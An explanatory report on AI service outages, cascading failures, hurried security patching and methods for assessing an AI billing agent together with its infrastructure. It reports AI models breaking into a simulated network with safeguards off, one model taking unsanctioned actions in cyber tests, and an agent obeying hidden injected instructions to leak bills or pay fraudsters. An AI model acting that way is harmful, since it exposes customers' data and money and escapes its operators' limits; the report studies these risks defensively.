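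|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | about 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Ticong calculated that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes, measured from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's. OpenAI said it had a fix in place for the routing error after about 34 minutes, so the true overlap depends on when the later errors occurred and how serious they were.

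The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause. They began within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI in Memphis. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that day that SpaceXAI had apologised to its partners, without naming them. However, Anthropic did not name a supplier, and it has many other sites that could have failed. Claude's outage also appears to have started seven minutes before Grok's, but status pages are too imprecise for that gap to mean much.

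The case for including ChatGPT is weaker. Its outage began 80 minutes after Claude's, and CircleID found no sign of a major incident at Azure, Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare that could explain all three outages. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge an incident, and its cloud service's records list none for that day. No common cause has been established.

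Suppose ChatGPT has a noticeable outage every ten days on average. The chance that one begins during a particular three-hour outage elsewhere is about 1.2%. If rival services have 40 such outages a year, a new ChatGPT outage should coincide with one of them about every two years. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's outage, especially if Claude and Grok had a shared cause and only one coincidence needs explaining. Cloudflare's status page shows that such coincidences do happen.

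The cause made no difference that morning to anyone who needed any of the three, but it does affect predictions. A company estimating β could calculate it twice, once counting 3 September as a shared failure and once as separate failures, and see whether its plans would change.

### When users move to another service

One theory about that morning is that problems at Grok and Claude led to ChatGPT's outage, rather than a shared supplier causing all three. ITPro mentions speculation on X that people switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but that doesn't confirm the theory or rule it out, because extra traffic can expose a routing fault that was harmless before.

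Such a move overloads a service that has too little spare capacity. Suppose three services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, the load on each of those rises to 105% of capacity, and they fail too. With n equal services, the others can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is about 67% for three. The relative size of the services also matters. If the remaining service had five times as many users as the failed ones combined, taking in all of their users would add only 20% to its load.

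Software can act faster than people, and it often repeats a failed request immediately. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how such retries prolonged an outage of OpenAI's models on Azure in Sweden on 29 September. A routine deployment at the busiest time of day emptied caches of recently used data. The empty caches and two other defects raised traffic to an internal service to about 20 times its usual level. The service ran out of network connections, and programs that received errors tried again, adding more requests.

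An automatic health check then made things worse. It required each server to connect to a database, and when a server could not, the system restarted it. The database was healthy, but the servers had run out of connections. Each restart left fewer servers to do the work, so more failed the check. For hours, engineers tried adding servers and computing power, but this did not solve the problem. Recovery began only when they removed the database requirement from the health check, more than five and a half hours after customers first noticed errors.

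Microsoft advises customers to have their programs wait longer after each failed attempt, for instance one second, then two, then four. This gives an overloaded service time to recover. It also makes each program slower to resume after a brief fault, but that is a minor drawback when thousands of programs are retrying.

A less obvious risk of changing services is that the model changes too. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even in more ordinary work, a company that has tested an agent with only one model doesn't know how it will behave with another. The replacement may also take over halfway through a task, with instructions written for the previous model.

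Ticong suggests practising the switch by temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. A rehearsal would also help with security, because an engineer who has to set up the backup's permissions during an outage may grant too much access, much as the engineer at the shop did.

### Cascades in interdependent networks

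Failures can also pass back and forth between two systems that depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the 2003 blackout in Italy. Power stations shut down, which disabled parts of the communications network that helped control the grid. This led more power stations to fail.

The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node is paired with one randomly chosen node in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. The researchers remove some nodes from the first network at random, which makes their partners fail. Any node cut off from the largest connected group left in its own network also fails, along with its partner. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

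For networks whose links are placed at random, the outcome follows from one equation. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node and S the fraction still working at the end. Then

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The equation for a single network is the same but without the square. With two networks, the square appears because a node has to belong to the main group in both.

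With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected main group until it has lost about 75% of its nodes, and the group shrinks gradually to nothing. The interdependent pair collapses after losing only about 39%. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and just beyond it almost none do. An operator watching the system decline slowly would get little warning of the collapse.

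The paper also reports that highly connected hubs, which help a single network survive random damage, make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another, and when that node fails early, the hub fails too.

Clouds resemble this model in that some of their parts depend on each other. In July, repairing the network required recovery software that itself depended on the network. But most of the model's other assumptions do not hold for clouds. Engineers choose dependencies deliberately, give important parts more than one supplier and repair faults within hours. The model also leaves out traffic, so it cannot describe the overload in Sweden. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner.

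On 30 September 2026, some Azure customers lost the connection between their own networks and Azure during an update. These customers connect through a pair of gateways, so that one can work while the other restarts. The update software marked the first gateway as healthy before it had loaded its settings, then restarted the second. Both gateways relied on the same service for their settings, and it was overloaded, so neither could load them. After about 30 minutes, the gateways reconnected using the last working settings, which they had stored locally and could load without that service.

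Cloud outages also tend to spread directly from one provider to many services, rather than from one service to the next. Barua, whose company sells outage monitoring, counted 19 other services that acknowledged problems caused by the Azure failure in July, and found no reports that their recovery set off further outages. This agrees with Stergiopoulos and colleagues' finding that cascades rarely travel four or five steps. Sixteen of the 19 still had incidents open after Azure had recovered, though some companies may only have been monitoring their services by then.

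The beta factor is usually the better model for a cloud region with many direct customers, while the network model is more useful for finding circular dependencies. Before an outage, engineers can check, for any two systems, whether each could restart without the other.

### Essential services and the cost of real redundancy

Banks, courts and hospitals rent computing from the same cloud providers as AI companies. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power to one of Google's three data-centre zones in London. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a misconfigured controller contributed to the failure, and that services had problems for about six hours. The outage affected organisations including HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail. A Microsoft outage that November affected police departments and schools as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

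These incidents are evidence of dependence on clouds, but most of the harm came from losing databases and office software, not AI. AI adds to the risk when an organisation relies on it to cope with another system's failure. Suppose a hospital plans to have an AI assistant answer patients' calls whenever its booking system is down. If both run in the same cloud region, an outage there will disable the assistant along with the booking system it was meant to cover for.

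Redundancy also depends on how far apart sites are. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. The same war affected data centres in both countries, even though sites in two countries would normally count as well separated.

There are many estimates of what outages cost. Haranas cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and a New Relic average of $1.85 million an hour for high-impact outages. New Relic sells monitoring software, and its average would be far too high for a small business. The cost of redundancy is less well documented, but some of it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

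For data centre operators, the main cost is spare capacity. Three equal sites can cover the loss of one only if a third of each is normally free. At Colossus 2's estimated cost, an idle third would tie up about $12 billion. Operators can reduce this waste by using the spare chips for work that can wait, such as training, and pausing it in an emergency.

Suppose an hour without AI costs a customer 10,000 dollars. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a second service would save about 392,000 dollars a year. A third would save less than 2,000 more, while halving β would save almost 22,000. The customer has to weigh these savings against a second contract, repeated testing whenever either model changes, and another set of credentials that somebody could steal.

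Average losses are a poor basis for planning at a hospital or water company, where a single four-hour outage could kill people. EU financial regulators now supervise some large technology providers directly, partly because so many banks depend on them. Supervision makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't provide an alternative when one occurs. Essential services therefore need a way to work without AI or the cloud, even if it is only a printed list of the day's appointments and staff who have practised using it.

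## How AI affects the infrastructure it depends on

Several outages at AI services began when someone changed a working system. Cloudflare's outage in 2025, which disrupted OpenAI and Anthropic, started with a change meant to tighten access to a database. AI had nothing to do with that change, but it now gives operators many more reasons to make similar changes.

AI models find software vulnerabilities, which operators hurry to repair before attackers with similar models can exploit them. Developers also write code faster with AI, so people have more changes to review and install. AI services run on the same servers and networks that are being changed. A good repair closes a route by which an attacker could reach a model, but a bad one can cut engineers off from the model they were using to find and repair flaws. AI can leave the infrastructure weaker or stronger, depending largely on whether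 people can check changes as fast as AI prompts them.

### How well AI finds flaws

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most AI servers, had more than a thousand vulnerabilities patched in October 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) attributes this figure to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who added that large software companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The NCSC blames these weaknesses on years of postponed upgrades and a failure to adopt even basic protections, and says AI did not create them.

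Whether a flaw's discovery strengthens or weakens infrastructure depends on whether a defender or an attacker finds it first. Tests of AI's hacking ability show what a model could do for either. The UK's AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak path planted for models to find, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

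*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. During the runs, the models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks.

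The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A company whose staff watch for intruders would be harder to break into. But an attacker could afford many failures, since ten median runs would cost $1,680.

Irregular, the company that built the test environments in Anthropic's four incidents, measured the same kind of progress on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level.

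Attackers don't need the newest model. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months at hacking tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of about seven months on one simulated network attack. It also reports that a test costing about $85 with one of Anthropic's models cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

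Real attacks took longer to increase than these results might suggest. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that none of them exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers used cheap models to reach more of the organisations that had left familiar weaknesses open.

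The NCSC responded to AISI's result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

### What a patch can cost

Patching within hours leaves little time to find out what a patch might break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage and that patches fail independently. The chance that n patches cause at least one outage is

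1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, an operator who installs 100 patches a month has a 39% chance of at least one outage that month. Installing 300 raises the chance to 78%, even though no single patch is riskier. If rushing also doubled the risk of each patch to 1%, the chance with 300 patches would be 95%.

Leaving the flaws open is also risky. Suppose each of the 300 flaws has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in during a month. The chance of at least one break-in is then about 26%. Outages are more likely, but break-ins can be more expensive. If an outage costs $100,000 and a break-in costs $2 million, installing all 300 patches costs an average of $150,000 in outages, while leaving all 300 flaws open costs an average of $600,000 in break-ins. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini (2026) quotes in *A failure of implementation*,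 compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

Most operators choose between patching now and testing the patch first. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance of an outage from 0.5% to 0.1%, saving an average of $400 per patch. The delay gives attackers an extra week, which carries about a quarter of the monthly risk and costs an average of $500. For a typical flaw, these amounts are close enough that either choice is reasonable.

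Some flaws are much more likely to be exploited than others, though, so it helps to sort them by that likelihood. If 250 of the 300 have only a tenth of the average chance of exploitation, delaying their patches by a week costs just $50 each. Testing those 250 patches and installing the other 50 immediately would cut the chance of an outage from 78% to 39%, the same as for 100 untested patches.

AI can remove the advantage of testing patches for minor flaws before installing them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers use AI models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so publishing a patch can make the flaw more dangerous for anyone who hasn't installed it. If that made the 250 minor flaws ten times as likely to be exploited, waiting a week to test their patches would cost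 $500 per patch, and the operator would do better to rush all 300 patches. If testing took one day instead of seven, the delay would cost only about $70 per patch, and testing the minor patches first would again be the better choice.

Many companies do not test quickly enough. Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities at machine speed while testing and deployment remain "stuck at human speed". Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and hired 1,000 contractors to help.

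### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of outages hit large American organisations. The table combines accounts from Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026), and Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026).

| Organisation | Date | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
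| Microsoft | 12 November | Email down for nearly a day; Teams and Copilot also affected | A dormant defect, heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Flights grounded for more than four hours; over 12,000 cancelled | A router problem in Arkansas and a flood of network traffic |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Delayed transactions | An internal software bug |
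| United Airlines | 16 November | Some pilots' applications down for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| Apple | 17 November | App Store and Apple Music disrupted | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Classified communications network down | Scheduled routine maintenance |

There is no evidence that AI-assisted hacking caused any of these outages. US officials looked for signs of a cyberattack and found none, and the affected companies also said there were none. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate event, and it was not clear who was responsible.

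The fullest explanation is Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), which attributes the outage to a defect in the version of Windows that ran on its email gateways, the servers that pass traffic to people's mailboxes. A July update had introduced the defect, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), and it lay dormant for months. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced gateway capacity by 14%, so each remaining server had to handle about 16% more traffic. Microsoft had also moved traffic from Teams, its messaging and meeting service, onto the same gateways, and it was the busiest time of the North American day.

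Under this load, the defect made servers stop responding. The system sent their traffic to other servers, which then stopped responding too, until more than 80% of the affected gateways had failed. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have caused no harm without the defect. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the defect and the load, because the failure required both.

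Copilot went down with the email service, so companies could not use it to deal with the outage.

### Was hurried patching to blame?

The evidence for blaming patching is strongest in the NSA's case. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had recently helped find vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on television that some systems did "not come back up" after the resulting patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's description, "scheduled routine maintenance", is consistent with his account, since installing patches is routine maintenance.

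The evidence about the banks is more mixed. The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches had caused the outages. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, treated this as settled, but Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the claim misleading because the Sun's report relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the banking outages, according to Forlini. Six days after Crosscheck's verdict, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that real-time security patching prompted by AI was causing banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan was in a position to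 know, though attributing the glitches to security improvements also reflects well on the bank.

Others see ordinary failures that happened to come close together. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had very little in common and were a decades-old kind of cascading failure, unrelated to writing or shipping code with AI. A magazine writer quoted in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence".

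These explanations are partly compatible, because a patch can start a failure that then spreads as a cascade. The argument that patching caused the failure is strong for the NSA, plausible for Bank of America and weak for the FAA, whose router problem nobody has publicly tied to a particular patch. Microsoft's outage is hard to classify. The defect arrived in a fix, but Microsoft has not said what the fix was for, and it denies that AI or agents caused the outage.

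Counts from Downdetector, a website where people report services that aren't working, can support either side. It received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but recorded only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. Both can be true because a few failures at very large services produce many complaints. The low number of outages also isn't strong evidence against the patching theory. If five is the average, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about a quarter of 30-day periods, and the counts of major outages exclude the small ones that most bad patches probably cause.

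AI may also have contributed by helping people write code faster, which leaves reviewers with more to check. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. Nobody has traced any of the November outages to code that AI wrote, but having more code and fewer checks is a reasonable worry for the future.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

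Some flaws are harder to patch because they lie in mathematics that many programs share. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that use different mathematics and should also resist quantum computers.

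The US government had referred to these discoveries in two notices three days earlier. In its own notice, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The notices may refer to different periods, since a weakness that nobody can exploit on a large scale today could still be serious for secrets that must be kept for years.

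AI systems depend on cryptography. Encryption hides the questions, documents and credentials sent between users and a model's servers, and it can hide the model's weights when a developer copies them between data centres. Digital signatures let a server check that a software update or a file of weights came from the right sender and that nobody has altered it. Many of the sign-in systems that control what an agent may do also use cryptography.

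Because the companies didn't name an algorithm, outsiders can't tell which of these protections the weaknesses affect. If the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who recorded the traffic between a company and a model could read it later, and model weights would be easier to steal in transit. If they affect signatures, an attacker might pass off a malicious update as genuine, so installing updates quickly, the usual remedy for other flaws, would be risky. A company that counts encryption, signed updates and secure sign-in as three barriers could find that they all fail for the same reason.

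Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and their critical systems earlier. A company with 360 changes to make would have to make 60 a month to finish in six months, compared with ten a month over three years. The total risk of an outage is the same on either schedule if each change gets the same testing, but rises if companies test less because they are rushing. Since Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat, most operators should have time to test.

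The new standards are also open to question. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. NIST assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that cryptography becomes trusted by surviving attempts to break it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so keeping the methods secret may give defenders only limited extra time.

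### Using AI to strengthen infrastructure

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems. Over two weeks, engineers at AISI used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A larger British government project, DROMOS, found hundreds of potential security issues in live government systems, according to Martin's account of the NCSC's annual report. The government has since allocated £70 million to a centre that will search for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

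Some developers give defenders early access to their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

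Early access to a model helps only organisations that can finish repairing their software before attackers have a similar model. If open models catch up in about seven months, a bank with 4,000 people working on the repairs may finish in time, while a small hospital may not know which of its programs need repair. The hospital still benefits when the makers of widely used software have early access, because it receives their patches, but it has to install them.

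AI can also reduce the number of flaws that need patching by helping with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test checks only the inputs somebody tried. This used to be so slow that experts needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with a partner called Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

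People can trust AI-written proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that engineers have separately verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. When a model makes things up, the proof therefore takes longer to produce, but the errors do not get through.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that cheap proofs could eventually replace the race to patch. That is some way off, because a proof covers only the property someone chose to state. One of the 123 results shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. Such proofs also wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because Railway's software deleted the volume as its designers intended.

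Britain is also planning Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will at first detect and block attacks inside organisations. These agents could block legitimate traffic by mistake, so they will need narrow permissions. The lack of such limits was at issue in the Kiro outage.

Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, warned in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. In its annual report in November, the agency said defenders would keep the structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them, but that this was "not a given". Both views may be right, because defenders can remove a flaw for good but, unlike attackers, have to keep services running while they do it.

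Steinhauer expects the wave of patches to peak and then decline as companies work through old flaws, but that also depends on how many flaws their new code adds. Suppose a company's software has 10,000 undiscovered flaws, AI finds a tenth of those remaining each month, and developers add 200 new ones a month. The company has about 1,000 flaws to repair in the first month, and the number gradually falls towards 200. If AI doubles both the share of flaws found each month and the amount of code written, and the new code is no safer, monthly repairs start at about 2,000 and fall towards 400. Finding flaws faster clears the backlog sooner, but the company needs safer new code to reduce the number of repairs after that.

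## Assessing the model and its infrastructure together

When a company has hundreds of flaws to repair each month, which ones it should repair first depends partly on what its AI systems might do with them. For example, a credential with too much access is more urgent if the agent that holds it sometimes follows instructions from strangers. Companies can easily miss this connection if one team tests the model and another checks the infrastructure.

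### Two checklists for a billing agent

Suppose an internet provider lets an AI agent answer customers' billing questions. The agent can look up accounts in a billing database, change a customer's plan and pay refunds. A separate service must approve any refund above $50.

The model team might take its checklist from a public catalogue, which can help engineers overlook fewer risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a long catalogue for general-purpose AI. It defines a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". But it describes the sources one at a time and puts cybersecurity in a separate section, so readers have to work out the combinations themselves.

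The two teams report the following:

| Team | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent grants about one refund in 200 that the customer isn't owed, usually for less than $50 | Low risk |
| Model | It obeys hidden instructions in one message out of 50, but in tests it revealed only the sender's own bill | Low risk |
| Model | It repeats a call when it gets no answer | Useful persistence |
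| Model | It tells customers that a change is complete when the tool reports success | Accurate in tests |
| Security | The agent's credential opens every customer's account, but only the agent can use it | Low risk |
| Security | One refund call in 500 times out after the money has gone | Within target |
| Security | A few plan changes fail after the tool has reported success, and staff correct them each month | Low risk |
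| Security | Refunds go through without approval when the approval service is down, about two hours a year | Low risk |

Each team's verdict is reasonable given what that team examined. In the model team's tests, for instance, the agent revealed only the sender's own bill because the test database contained only one customer.

### The same agent in a paired table

For the second assessment, the teams put the model faults in the rows of a table and the infrastructure faults in the columns. In each cell, they write any harm that the two faults would cause together but not separately. A dash means they found little or none.

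| | Credential opens every account | Refund call times out after paying | Tool reports success for a failed change | Refunds skip approval during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants refunds that aren't owed | – | – | – | Pays large refunds by mistake |
| Obeys hidden instructions | Sends a stranger other customers' bills | – | – | Pays large refunds to a fraudster |
| Repeats unanswered calls | – | Pays the same refund several times | – | – |
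| Trusts reported success | – | – | Tells customers they have cancelled when they haven't | – |

Five of the 16 pairs matter, and none of them appears on either checklist. Two involve behaviour that the model team had recorded as good. For example, repeating an unanswered call is sensible when the first call failed, but harmful when the first call worked and only the answer was lost.

The timeout causes the repeated refund, and the broad credential removes the barrier that would have limited a leak to one bill. A busy billing day could slow the refund tool and overload the approval service at the same time. The agent might then pay the same large refund several times without approval. This table has no cell for that outcome because it takes three faults.

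The company should repair the credential first, even though the pair involving timeouts is the most frequent. If the agent pays 50,000 refunds a year averaging $30, about 100 will time out, and paying those twice would cost the company an extra $3,000. A fraudster who sends 50 messages with hidden instructions has about a 64% chance of getting the agent to obey at least one, and could then reach every customer's bills.

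Fixing one infrastructure weakness can deal with every model failure that combines with it. If the agent's credential opens only the current customer's account, the agent can't send anyone else's bills, whatever made it try. A unique number on each refund lets the billing system ignore repeated requests. The agent's software can reread the record after every change, and can hold large refunds until the approval service is back online. Fixing a model failure is harder, because training a model to resist hidden instructions makes it follow them less often but rarely eliminates the problem.

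Even without a table, an experienced security engineer might have objected to the credential. The double refunds and false cancellations would have been harder to foresee, because they depend on details that only the model team had observed. Nobody appears to have tested whether a paired table helps assessors find such problems by having two groups assess the same system, one with the table and the other with separate checklists.

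### Probabilistic risk assessment

The table depends on the teams listing the right faults. Teams can search for faults more systematically using several established methods, including the probabilistic risk assessment that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted to AI.

Assessors begin with a description of the AI system and a list of its "aspects", which fall into four groups. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, including unintended access. Impact domains are the parts of society it could harm. Assessors then imagine each aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays the same, and consider what harm becomes possible.

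They also look for harm from both competence and incompetence. The billing agent could do damage by misreading a bill, or by skilfully carrying out a fraudster's instructions. Wisakanto and colleagues consider combinations of the two especially important, as when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

Assessors then trace each harm step by step, forwards from its source or backwards from the damage. They rate its severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8, and a standard table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card gives the highest level in each group of aspects, because an average could make one serious risk look moderate. A log records the evidence and assumptions behind every rating.

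Assessors identify combined risks using a matrix that pairs each aspect with every other. For each pair, they consider whether it opens a new route to harm, worsens an existing one or changes its nature. Pairing "follows written instructions" with "can open every account" would reveal the leak of customers' bills. The report card shows these results in separate columns. Combinations of three or more aspects are too numerous to check one by one, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats.

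The matrix is optional, and the quicker versions of the assessment leave it out. It also pairs features of the AI system rather than faults, so an assessor who lists "can pay refunds" still has to think of the case where the refund tool pays and then fails to respond. The paper describes an early version of the method's workbook that had only begun user testing, so there is little evidence of how well it works in practice.

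### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better at finding accidents in which every part works as designed. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which signals to the computer that the craft has touched down. The computer switches off the thrusters, as it is designed to do after landing, while the craft is still in the air, and the craft crashes.

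*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen.

For the billing agent, the losses might be the company's money and its customers' privacy. The diagram would show the agent sending commands to the billing system and receiving results from it. Google, which applies STPA to its own services, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take a needed action, take a wrong or inadequate one, take one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. The billing agent would be acting at the wrong time if it paid a refund again while the first payment was still going through.

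Analysts then check for four possible causes: the agent decides badly, it receives wrong feedback or none, its command never reaches the billing system, or the billing system malfunctions. The double refund comes from missing feedback, and the false cancellation from wrong feedback. An analyst who checks all four causes for every command should therefore find both faults, even if neither team has listed them.

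An outage at Google in 2021 shows why feedback deserves this attention. A program reduced the computing quota of any internal service that consistently used less than its share. The program worked as designed, but it received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and calculated a much smaller quota than the service needed. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody was notified, and the reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect. Google's engineers had worked hard on the program's calculations but understood less well where its data came from. A company could make the same mistake if it tests its model thoroughly but never checks the information that tools return to the model.

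STPA produces a list of scenarios and a set of constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet. It doesn't estimate probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper that applies STPA to advanced AI, gives the constraint that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities. Suppose the internet provider gives its billing agent a more capable model but leaves the agent's limits unchanged. The new model and the old limits may both be free of faults, but together they could violate the constraint.

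*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. When a user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and sends the colleague an email that reveals the details of the appointment. The calendar and the email tool both work properly, but using one after the other causes the leak. Software can directly enforce some constraints on how agents use tools.

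Doshi and colleagues turn the constraint into a rule that emails to people who weren't invited to the event must not contain private details. Separate software applies the rule to each tool call before it runs, so the agent can't ignore it. Other rules can require an action, allow it without confirmation or make the user confirm it. The team built a formal model of the system and had a program search all sequences of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The guarantee depends on tools labelling private data correctly, and the team had not yet built the software for a real agent.

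### Starting from where the system should work

Khlaaf borrows an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Similarly, Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, and that assessors should therefore examine one application at a time.

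Assessors describe the application under several headings: its field, the people involved, how data and commands enter and leave, the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. They then go through the headings and look for hazards that arise from interactions between them. They record each hazard in a table, with its trigger, its effects and a rating that combines severity and frequency. They propose a remedy and rate the hazard again, repeating this until they have dealt with every unacceptable risk.

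One row of Khlaaf's table can describe a combined fault from cause to harm. The row for the "Not a Number" error that made a vehicle accelerate starts with imprecise arithmetic in the code and ends with injury or death. But an assessor has to think of a combination before adding it to the table, and Khlaaf leaves others to estimate likelihood.

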